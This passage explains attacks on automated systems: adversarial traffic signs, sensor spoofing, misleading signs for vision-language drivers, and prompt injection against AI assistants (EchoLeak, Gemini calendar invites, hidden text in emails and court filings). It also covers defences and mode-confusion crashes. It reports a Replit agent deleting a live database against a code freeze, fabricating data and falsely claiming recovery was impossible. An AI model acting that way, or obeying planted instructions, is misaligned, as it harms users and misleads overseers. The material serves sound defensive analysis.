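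min over *δ* in *D* of the average over *t* of *J*(*f*(*t*(*x* + *δ*)), *z*)

Here *t* stands for one combination of distance, angle and light. The researchers limited the change to the sign's surface and made it look like graffiti, which people notice but tend to ignore.

### Altered stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. This worked in every picture they took from fixed positions, at distances of up to 40 feet. When they filmed the sign from a moving car, it worked in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. The classifier recognised an unaltered sign every time.

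The conditions favoured the attack. The researchers had built the classifier themselves and used full knowledge of it to design the stickers. They drove at no more than 20 mph and cropped the sign out of each frame by hand. With less careful cropping, the stickers produced the intended wrong answer about 70% of the time. Some of the errors were also by small margins. In one picture, the classifier gave the speed limit sign a score of 0.39 and the stop sign 0.30, so a slightly different classifier might have identified the sign correctly.

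A real car needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene, because nobody crops the picture first. Other researchers tested the altered signs on detectors and reported the result in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their attack did fool a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs had consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system.

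### Tests on commercial cars

A successful attack on one car doesn't show how vulnerable cars are in general. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from best-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks meant to hide a sign, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. Because they could not inspect the cars' software, they designed the stickers using publicly available networks and hoped the effect would transfer. They drove towards altered stop signs and 25 mph signs and recorded whether the car displayed the sign to the driver.

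Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and network, 28 failed in every run. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks transferred to an unfamiliar system. The other two combinations worked in all three runs, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. That commercial model was therefore more vulnerable to these two attacks than the academic networks were.

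Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for many of the failures. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. A car that remembers signs this way needs to recognise the sign only once as it approaches.

Suppose a car has *m* independent chances to recognise a sign, and an attack succeeds with probability *p* at each one. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time, which has probability *pᵐ*. To make the car register a sign that isn't there, it needs to succeed only once, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵐ*. If *p* is 50% and *m* is 5, the attacker has about a 3% chance of hiding a sign and a 97% chance of faking one.

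The real gap is probably smaller, because the chances are not independent. A sticker that fools the software at 15 metres will usually fool it at 14 metres too, and one that works at every distance defeats the memory. The effect can still be large. Wang and colleagues found that the attack by Eykholt's team, tested on the type of network it was designed for, hid the sign in 57% of frames on average, but they estimated that it would hide the sign for a whole approach only 6.6% of the time.

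But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the only car that an attack fooled had it. Differences between the manufacturers' recognition software probably matter too. The tests also included only three runs per combination, all at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park. Wang and colleagues tried only to hide signs from these cars, although they reason that an attacker would do better to fake signs.

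### Projected people and flashing signs

An earlier study, *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020), reported that false objects can affect commercial systems. When the researchers inserted a stop sign into a digital billboard advertisement for 125 milliseconds, Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, stopped the car in the middle of the road. Autopilot also braked for a picture of a pedestrian that the researchers projected onto the road. The Mobileye 630, a camera-based system that warns drivers, gave false notifications about projected and flashing road signs.

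An attacker can make these "phantoms" without optimising the image or knowing anything about the software. The picture looks like a stop sign, and the network correctly recognises it as one. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) says such attacks exploit what a model is meant to do. For the same reason, Nassi and colleagues say phantoms are not bugs. But the software has a fault in the broader sense, because nobody trained it to tell a real person from a picture of one.

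Nassi and colleagues trained four small networks to classify whether an object's light, surroundings, surface and depth look real. In their tests, the combined networks caught 99.4% of phantoms and never rejected a real object. The second result matters more for safety, because ignoring a real pedestrian would be much worse than occasionally braking for no reason. However, the system might still reject real objects on the road.

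### Lidar and satellite positioning

A pedestrian projected onto the road is flat, so a lidar would measure only the road surface. But an attacker can mislead lidar with false laser pulses. Lidar calculates distance from the time each pulse takes to return, and, as *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains, it treats a false pulse as genuine. By timing these pulses well, an attacker can add points to the car's three-dimensional picture of its surroundings, and enough points in the right arrangement look like an obstacle.

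An attacker can also hide a real obstacle from lidar. *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021) describes moving some of an object's points elsewhere so that the software no longer recognises the object. In *You Can't See Me* (2022), false echoes cause the sensor to discard the genuine ones. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) uses lidar spoofing to distort the car's estimate of its own position, which could make the car drift even if it detects every object correctly.

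The equipment limits these attacks. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the sensor, and the 2021 work assumed that the attacker's device could affect at most 200 points within an angle of 10 degrees. According to *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023), a spoofing device can reach only one lidar at a time, so a second lidar elsewhere on the car may still detect the obstacle. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey, reports that newer lidars have security features that make it harder to inject a chosen shape, but it also describes a way to erase objects without synchronising with the sensor.

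Satellite positioning has a similar weakness, because a receiver may accept a counterfeit signal. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), another survey, says that such signals can make an automated vehicle leave its route. A car that also uses lidar, wheel counters and a map should detect a sudden jump in its satellite position, but it would have more trouble detecting a false position that drifts slowly from the true one.

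### What several types of sensor add

Using several sensors helps only if the software handles disagreements between them well. Suppose a car brakes whenever either its camera or its lidar reports an obstacle. An attacker can then stop the car by fooling one sensor, but has to fool both to hide a real obstacle. If the car instead brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, the attacker has to fool both to stop the car, but can hide a real obstacle by fooling just one.

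Nassi and colleagues believe Tesla had chosen the more cautious rule, so the car braked for a projected pedestrian even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors detected nothing. That seems the better choice when the possible obstacle is a person, but sudden braking can also be dangerous, as Uber's rear-end collisions suggest.

*SoK* (2025), a review that follows sensor attacks through to their effects on driving, lists several lidar attacks that lead to a collision only if the software gives the lidar more weight than the other sensors. An attacker might get round this by fooling two types of sensor together. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes a coordinated attack on camera and lidar, which would defeat a simple check that the two agree. But the attacker would have to place both false signals consistently while the car moved, which is much harder than putting a sticker on a sign.

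### Written signs and vision-language models

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and produces text, such as "stop" or "turn left". Such a model can interpret an unusual sign that its developers didn't anticipate, but it may also follow a sign that has no authority over traffic.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether signs with printed instructions could mislead a research driving system. When the system used OpenAI's GPT-4o, it took the wrong action the researchers intended in 81.9% of attempts, compared with 2.1% without a misleading sign, in street scenes they had not used to design the signs. With InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate rose less, from 33% to 51%.

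Burbano and colleagues also put a sign on an obstacle in front of a small robot car. With the sign, GPT-4o chose to drive forward 87.8% of the time, up from 4.3% without it. Its written explanation included the risk that the robot might hit something if it moved forward, but cited the sign as a reason to think it was safe. The researchers attribute GPT-4o's generally higher rates of being misled to its better reading. If they are right, better models could be easier to mislead in this way, unless developers also train them to judge which writing to obey.

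The attack took some preparation. In one test, a plain "Proceed" sign failed until the researchers changed its colours. They assumed the attacker knew the system's instructions and could try out signs on the model beforehand. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

Developers can't simply make a self-driving car ignore writing, because it has to obey real road signs. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a model with no defense against misleading signs was instructed to drive ahead but turned right because a billboard said "TURN RIGHT". The same model drove past a "Road Closed" sign. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats misleading signs as a form of prompt injection, which also affects assistants that read mail or listen to speech.

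These experiments used edited pictures, simulators and a small robot car, not commercial cars. A commercial system could have a separate monitor that brakes for obstacles regardless of what the language model has read. Such a monitor would have protected the robot car, but it would not stop a car from turning into a closed street with no obstacles in it.

### Attacks in tests and errors on the road

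A false signal that fools a sensor in a test can cause a crash only if it lasts long enough to change the car's path, other sensors and any driver fail to correct it, and someone or something is in the way. In the cars that Wang and colleagues tested, hiding a stop sign from the detection system removed its symbol from the display, but an attentive driver would still have seen the sign.

These attacks also require someone who wants to carry them out. A person who wants to cause crashes at a junction can cover or remove the stop sign, which works on human drivers too. Adversarial stickers and lidar spoofers do not appear to have caused any confirmed crashes. The risk could grow as driverless fleets do, because people would soon report a missing sign but might leave odd graffiti for weeks, and every car with the same software could misread it.

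Ordinary conditions already cause similar errors. A low sun can hide a traffic light from a camera, and a photograph of a cyclist on the back of a van is an unintended phantom. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* reports that an empty Zoox robotaxi encountered heavy smoke from a fire in Las Vegas on 20 June 2026. The smoke hid the emergency scene, and nobody had put out cones. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car drove into the smoke, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from remote staff. Nobody was hurt.

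Zoox recalled all 105 of its cars because the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The company said it had found no other such event, but this is weak evidence that the problem is rare, since the fleet was small and the affected software had been on the road for only two months. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the top US car-safety official had complained a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers.

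As an interim measure, Zoox did more to keep its cars away from active fires, and on 15 July it released software that is better at detecting heavy smoke. Dust, steam and fog can also hide a road. A car that always drove slowly enough to stop within the distance its sensors could see would be safer in all these conditions, and when someone had deliberately blinded a sensor.

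## Hidden instructions to AI assistants

Attackers can exploit microphones as well as cameras. In *DolphinAttack* (2017), researchers gave voice assistants commands that people nearby could not hear. They tested seven speech recognition systems, including Siri and Alexa, on 16 types of device. They started FaceTime on iPhones, played music on an Amazon Echo and interfered with the navigation system of an Audi.

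People can't hear sounds above about 20 kilohertz. The attacker takes a spoken command *m*(*t*) and uses it to vary the strength of a tone above that limit, so the sound sent out is (1 + *m*(*t*)) cos(*ωt*). A perfect microphone would pass on only this high tone, which is useless to speech software. A real microphone distorts the sound slightly, and its output includes a small amount of the signal's square:

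(1 + *m*(*t*))² cos²(*ωt*) = ½ (1 + 2*m*(*t*) + *m*(*t*)²)(1 + cos(2*ωt*))

The device filters out the very high frequencies. Among the terms left is *m*(*t*), the original command, which the software then recognises as speech.

The inaudible signal worked from at most about 175 centimetres, according to *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023), a survey. *Light Commands* (2020) extended the range to more than 100 metres by using a laser whose brightness varied with the command. Microphones convert such light into a signal as if it were sound. The beam also worked through clear glass windows, so an attacker outside a house could command a speaker inside and, through it, perhaps a smart lock.

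These assistants obeyed commands without checking who had given them, but an attacker had to be close to the device or have a clear view of it. Many newer assistants read email, which anyone can send from anywhere.

### How prompt injection works

Assistants built on large language models can read mail, web pages and calendars, and many can also send messages, change appointments or run programs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which the user types the malicious instructions, from indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in outside material that the assistant reads. Here, "prompt injection" means the indirect kind, which is the danger to users.

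*Indirect Prompt Injection*, a guide by the security company Akamai, attributes the problem to combining trusted instructions with untrusted text. The model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and whatever the assistant has fetched as one long sequence. Developers can label the fetched text and train the model not to follow instructions in it. But the model's use of those labels is only learned behavior, and nothing guarantees it. A car's basic CAN bus has a similar weakness.

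Suppose Maria asks her AI assistant every morning to summarise her new mail. As a joke, the secretary of her gardening club has added a line in white letters to the club's newsletter, telling any AI assistant to put a reminder about watering the tomatoes in the reader's calendar. Maria can't see the line, but the assistant's software reads the text and ignores its colour.

The software places the newsletter after Maria's request and passes both to the model. The model writes the summary and also produces a command to create a calendar entry. The software checks that the command is correctly formatted and that Maria has given the assistant access to her calendar. Both checks succeed, so it creates the entry. Maria reads an ordinary summary and is puzzled on Saturday when her phone reminds her about the tomatoes.

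The secretary never had access to Maria's calendar and didn't need it, because the assistant had access. If Maria had also let the assistant send mail or pay bills, a hostile sender could have tried to use those powers too.

### EchoLeak

In 2025 the company Aim Security found a flaw of this kind, known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search an organisation's mail and documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how it worked. An attacker sent an email containing instructions. When Copilot retrieved the email, the instructions led it to collect other data it could access and encode it in a request the attacker could observe.

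The victim did not have to click on anything. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) calls this the first "zero-click" attack on a language-model product in real use. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot that also began with an email but leaked data only if the user clicked a link. Microsoft learned of the flaw in February 2024 and fixed it in July.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the fault in its own service and knew of no customers attacked this way. But such leaks can be hard to notice. In ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, the request carrying the stolen data came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might not have seen it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after researchers reported it.

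EchoLeak depended on Copilot being able to read text from outsiders, access private data and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities would have stopped the leak, but an office assistant without them would be much less useful.

### The Gemini calendar study

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed that prompt injection could also operate devices in a home. They sent calendar invitations with instructions in the title to their own Google accounts, then asked Gemini, Google's assistant, about upcoming events. The part of Gemini that reads the calendar could not start the part that controls home devices, but it passed its output to a central model that could. The researchers worded the instructions so that this model would wait for an everyday reply from the user, such as thanks, before acting. When they thanked Gemini, it opened the windows, switched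 on the boiler or turned on the lights.

Other invitations made the assistant delete appointments, reveal the user's approximate location or start a Zoom video call that showed the user to the attacker. The paper covers 14 scenarios, including one taken from earlier work (false information planted in the assistant's long-term memory) and one that it only outlines (a worm that would spread through users' contacts).

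Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats as high to critical. Their own list gives 10 of 14, which is 71%; counting the two versions of the Zoom attack separately would give 11 of 15 and explain the difference. They adapted the method from ISO/SAE 21434, the car security standard, and combined a score for impact with one for likelihood. The likelihood score averaged six marks out of three, for things such as the equipment and expertise an attacker would need. Most attacks scored

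(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

and anything from 2.4 upwards counted as "very likely". This measures how easy an attack is, which is different from how often anyone attempts it. Even turning on the lights came out as a high risk, because the rules treated it as a moderate harm that was very easy to cause. The attack also depended on the invitation reaching the victim's calendar, which some users' settings prevent if the sender is a stranger.

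The researchers informed Google in February 2025. Google replied that it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and classifiers that look for injected instructions. It also said it had rerun the original attacks, with variations, to check the fixes. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on working products. Nassi and colleagues estimated that a good set of defences would reduce the risks to between very low and medium, but they based this on rescoring the attacks, without testing the defences.

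### Attacks in 2026

People outside research have since started planting hidden instructions. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda analysed a campaign of fraudulent emails that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The visible text was meant to get the recipient to open a dangerous attachment. If the recipient overlooked the message, the hidden text could make an assistant's summary describe the email as genuine or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

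Some litigants have hidden instructions to AI systems in court filings. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes a petition in Brazil in which lawyers told the court's AI system to challenge their case only superficially. The system flagged and blocked the instruction. In Connecticut, a man representing himself hid white text in his filings that asked any AI reviewer to agree with him. The court said it did not use AI to review filings, and it took away his right to file electronically. The hidden text could still have influenced an AI tool if his opponent's lawyers had used one to review the documents.

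Researchers also keep finding security flaws in widely used products. In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* reported attacks that made xAI's Grok leak users' personal data and Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a password. A researcher had warned of the Grok flaw in June, and it was still unfixed when the article came out.

An injection can also outlast the conversation if it changes what the assistant remembers. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* explains that a planted fact or instruction might influence an answer weeks later, after the user has forgotten the web page it came from. A security specialist quoted there says researchers have so far demonstrated this attack much more than criminals have used it.

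### How often attacks succeed

AI companies publish some success rates for injection attacks in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one, and Google for none.

The table also includes results from Anthropic's work on browser safeguards and from its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures, and The Decoder reported the Opus 5 figures in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

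| Model | Who measured | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Anthropic | Web browsing; an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% with no safeguards, 1.4% with improved ones |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Anthropic | Operating a computer through its screen; at least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% with no safeguards, 57.1% with them |
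| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Anthropic | 129 browser scenarios in its own software | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan, a security firm | General test, 15 attempts | 2.0%, against 5.5% for Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 (July 2026) | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | 72 scenarios, 10 times each, with an automatic check on actions | 0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | The same scenarios, with OpenAI's automatic check | 5.83% |

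The tests differ too much for the rows to form a single trend. In the Opus 4.6 test without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If attempts were independent, the second figure would be almost 100%. The gap suggests that every variation the attacker tried failed in some situations, while attacks succeeded quickly in others. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so readers can infer little about the risk from the model's name alone.

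Trajectory Labs' result is impressive, and the improvement since early 2026 looks real. However, 720 failed attacks do not show that the success rate is zero. Kalra and Paddock's formula for crash-free miles gives an upper limit of 3.0/720, or 0.4%, with 95% confidence. Ten runs of one scenario are hardly independent tests, so it's safer to count the 72 scenarios, which gives a limit of about 4%. Neither limit covers attacks of a different kind. Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the models it tested, whereas a determined attacker would.

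Anthropic also commissioned and published the comparison with OpenAI. It disclosed that OpenAI had released a newer version of its automatic check since the test, and that the test left out the protections in both companies' browser extensions.

Even a low success rate can matter because email is cheap to send. If an attack works on one assistant in 1,000 and a criminal sends it to 100,000 people whose assistants read it, about 100 attacks will succeed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

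### Training, filters and separation

Developers can train a model to ignore injected instructions by showing it examples of them. This adds no delay for the user, and it probably explains part of the improvement in Anthropic's figures. But training doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore every injected instruction. An overly cautious model may also refuse to follow harmless directions in a document, such as the steps of a recipe the user has asked it to turn into a shopping list.

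Filters examine the text before it reaches the model. A simple one removes invisible characters and white text. It would have prevented the reminder Maria received, but not if the secretary had written the line in black. More elaborate filters use another model to look for attempted instructions. They take computing time and sometimes block innocent material. Testers who adapt their attacks to a particular filter can often get past it, even if it stops nearly all standard attacks.

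A system called CaMeL separates trusted requests from untrusted data. In Maria's case, one model would receive only her request and write a short program to fetch the new mail, summarise it and display the summary. A second model would read the newsletter and return text, but it could not use any tools. The planted line could not add a calendar entry because the program would have no step for doing so.

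If Maria asked the assistant to put the club's meetings in her calendar, the program would need a step that adds them, using dates from the newsletter. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its origin and checks a rule before every action. A rule might allow the assistant to use a date from an outsider's email, but not the address of someone to invite.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing assistants, CaMeL lost only a modest amount of usefulness and was much more secure than several simpler defences, including marking outside text as data and repeating the user's request after it. However, someone has to write CaMeL's rules, and a request like "do what the builder's email asks" is hard to plan without reading the email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the programs use a restricted form of Python, some of whose features make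 it difficult to prove where information can flow. The separation also can't stop a summary of a dishonest newsletter from being misleading.

Limits on an assistant's permissions apply regardless of what the model has read. If Maria's assistant could view her calendar but not change it, no email could make it create an entry, though she would have to add appointments herself. Nassi and colleagues advise users to review what their assistants are allowed to do, but they don't want security to depend on these reviews, since most people are not experts. Permissions can also be too coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that an assistant allowed to send email can put private data into a plausible message.

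### Asking the user to approve

An assistant can keep broad permissions but ask the user to confirm before it uses them. Google added such confirmation requests after the calendar study, and Barracuda recommends them for payments and changes to suppliers' details. They protect users only if users read them and can recognise one they should refuse.

The best published evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software. It originally asked users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and the company's August 2026 figure was 97%. These rates alone don't show that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. But 62% of users had at some point turned the requests off or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands, which can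 do almost anything on a computer.

Anthropic also reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% refused after 50 or more requests. This resembles automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely after it has worked well.

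An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught six that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

Real users might do better, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the results when it made the classifier the default, so it had an interest in showing that people are poor reviewers.

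In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted during real work at Anthropic, and blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review changes to important systems.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must have been about taste more than safety, but they show that people were reading the plans. An assistant that asked rarely, and explained why it was asking, might get more careful answers. It could tell Maria that the reminder came from the newsletter and that she hadn't asked for it. To do that, the software would have to track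 where the instruction came from, as CaMeL does.

### The Replit deletion

An assistant can also do serious damage without being attacked. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, which provides tools for writing software. He had told the agent to freeze the code, but Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reported that it deleted a live database during the freeze. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin said the agent then fabricated reports and user data. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

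The model itself produced the harmful command, unlike in the ChatGPT data leak of 2023. Neither filtering out planted instructions nor establishing who had authority would have helped, because the relevant instruction came from Lemkin, the user with authority, and the agent acted against it.

Limited permissions would have protected against this mistake as well as against an attack. The freeze seems to have been only a sentence in the conversation, which the model could disregard just as it can disregard a label around an email. If Replit had enforced the freeze by withdrawing the agent's access to the live database, the command would have failed. Anthropic's engineers similarly say that their classifier blocks a dangerous action whether it results from an injection, a misunderstanding or a model taking too much initiative.

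A way to undo the action also helps, if the user knows about it. The agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a function that restores an app, including its database, to an earlier state. Replit did recover the data, according to the university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin seemed to believe the agent at first, and a user with less public attention might have accepted its answer and started over.

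## Displays and controls that mislead the user

The Replit agent gave Lemkin false information about his database, but a display can also mislead its user when everything on it is true. Many machines respond differently to the same action depending on their mode. Mode confusion occurs when a user takes an action that suits the mode they think the machine is in, but gets a different result because the machine is in another mode.

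### Two state machines that stop agreeing

In a car with driver assistance, the speed control may work without the steering function. After a fatal crash near Spring, Texas, the NTSB (2021) noted that Tesla's Autopilot needs both. When NTSB investigators tested a similar car at the scene, they could switch on the speed control, but the steering function was not available on that stretch of road.

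Suppose a car switches on both steering assistance and speed control when the driver presses a button. A firm tug on the wheel ends the steering assistance but leaves the speed control on, and the brake pedal ends both. The driver, Anna, thinks the assistance as a whole is either on or off, and that a tug is a small correction that changes nothing. The table describes the car and Anna's mental model as two state machines, each with a list of states and a rule for moving between them.

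| Input | The car | Anna's mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Button | Off → steering and speed | Off → on |
| Tug on the wheel | Steering and speed → speed only | On → on |
| Brake pedal | Any state → off | Any state → off |

Anna presses the button to turn on driver assistance, and she correctly understands that the car is controlling both its steering and its speed. Then she tugs the wheel to avoid a pothole. The car stops steering but keeps controlling its speed, and she thinks it is still doing both. When she relaxes her grip, the car drifts out of its lane at 60 mph. Another driver might assume that a tug turns everything off, as the brake does. He would keep steering, but the car could surprise him by speeding up when the road ahead cleared.

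To state this exactly, let *m* be the car's state and *u* the driver's mental state after the same series of inputs, and let *r*(*m*) be what the driver ought to believe when the car is in state *m*. The design avoids mode confusion for this driver if

*r*(*m*) = *u*

after every possible series of inputs. Anna's model has no state that corresponds to "speed only", so the equation fails as soon as the car enters it. The shortest series that leads there is the button followed by a tug.

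Three car states and two mental states give only six combinations to check, but an airliner's autopilot has far too many to check by hand. John Rushby, a computer scientist, showed that this could be done with a model checker, a program that explores every reachable combination of system state and mental state and prints the inputs that lead to a disagreement. He applied it to a surprise that researchers had observed in a simulator of the MD-88 airliner. The autopilot was climbing to an altitude the crew had set and, as it got close, switched automatically to a mode for levelling off. The captain then adjusted the rate of climb. A moment earlier this would have been harmless, but in the new mode it cancelled the levelling off, and the aircraft climbed past the set altitude.

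Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a similar method that also accounts for what the display shows and what the user needs to do. They looked for cases where the user believes the machine is in one state when it is in another, doesn't know about something the machine can do, or expects it to do something it can't.

These methods show that a confusion is possible but not how often it will happen, and they need a reasonable guess at what users believe. They are still useful because designers can apply them before building the machine. For Anna's car, the designer could make a tug end both functions, which would remove the "speed only" state from this sequence. The car could instead sound a distinct tone and show that steering has ended, but that would work only if Anna noticed the signal and knew what it meant.

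### Two airline accidents

*Rise of Concerns About AI* cites the China Airlines Flight 006 accident in its warning about handoffs. In February 1985, one of the Boeing 747's four engines lost power over the Pacific, which pulled the aircraft to the right. The captain concentrated on the falling airspeed and left the autopilot on. The autopilot kept the wings nearly level by correcting more and more to the left, which made the flight seem steadier than it was. It could not use the rudder, the control best suited to the problem. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived through cloud. The crew thought that their attitude instruments had failed and that all four engines had stopped. They regained control after falling about 30,000 feet, and everyone survived.

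On Asiana Flight 214, in July 2013, the pilots believed the automatic throttle was maintaining their speed as they approached San Francisco. The Boeing 777 was too high, and the pilot flying had selected a mode that made it start to climb. He responded by disconnecting the autopilot and pulling the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot has put them. The aircraft became much too slow and hit a seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died. The NTSB blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach, but also cited the complexity of the automatic systems and shortcomings in Boeing's documentation and the airline's training.

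The Asiana pilots had the word "HOLD" on their displays, but they also needed a better understanding of what the mode did. A clearer indication might have helped the China Airlines crew more than the Asiana pilots, because the China Airlines crew could have seen the autopilot's growing correction only indirectly, from the position of the control wheel. In both cases the instruments showed the airspeed, and closer attention to them would probably have prevented the accident.

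### The accelerator in Katy, Texas

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The street has a 30 mph speed limit and ends at a junction where drivers must turn right, but the car went straight on. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 driver assistance system. Data from the car showed that he then overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator, and that the car was going faster than 70 mph when it crashed.

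Pressing the accelerator overrides cruise control without switching it off. In an older Model S manual, Tesla explains that the driver can accelerate at any time and that the car returns to its set speed when the driver releases the pedal. In Autopilot, steering assistance can continue during the override, and the car displays a warning that cruise control will not brake. A driver who feels the car steering could easily assume that it will also stop for an obstacle.

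At least one driver seems to have made this mistake. In Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, a man using Autopilot kept his foot on the accelerator while he reached for a dropped phone. The car drove through a T-junction and killed a woman standing beside a parked vehicle. He later testified that he had expected the system to help if he made a mistake.

Nobody has established that the driver in Katy believed something similar. Fortune (2026) reports that he told police the self-driving software was on, and interprets the NTSB's findings as suggesting that the software was not to blame. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he also said he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The searches make it more plausible that he pressed the pedal deliberately, but they don't show what he was doing that evening.

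Electrek (2026) suggests another explanation. FSD may have done something unexpected near the turn, and the driver may have reached for the brake, hit the accelerator and kept pressing in panic. People make such errors, and might be more likely to when their feet have been resting away from the pedals. There is no public evidence that the car did anything to startle him, but Electrek is right that an override doesn't settle the matter, since the system's design could have contributed to it.

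The NTSB has confirmed the override and the speed, but not yet the probable cause. Its preliminary report doesn't state how long the pedal was down or whether FSD was still steering. Covering Katy News' *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash* reports that Tesla had said the driver kept the pedal fully pressed until the collision, and that prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July. If Tesla's data are right, the car followed his input as designed. That leaves open whether a car should accelerate to 70 mph towards a house because the driver is pressing the pedal. Some cars limit acceleration when a driver floors the pedal towards an obstacle, but usually only at low speeds, because a driver sometimes needs full power to get out of danger.

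### Whether a Tesla detects that it can't see

Anna's tug on the wheel changed her car's state. A driver-assistance system can also change state without any input from the driver, for example when low sun blinds a camera. The driver may see the glare but cannot directly tell how badly it affects the software. Dietterich and Horvitz hoped that AI systems would anticipate when a person needed to take control and give that person the critical information. To do this in poor visibility, a car must first detect that its view has become unreliable.

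NHTSA is investigating whether Teslas can do so. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002, which can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles. This figure counts vehicles equipped with FSD, whether or not they have failed. The agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and planned to examine six more incidents that might be related.

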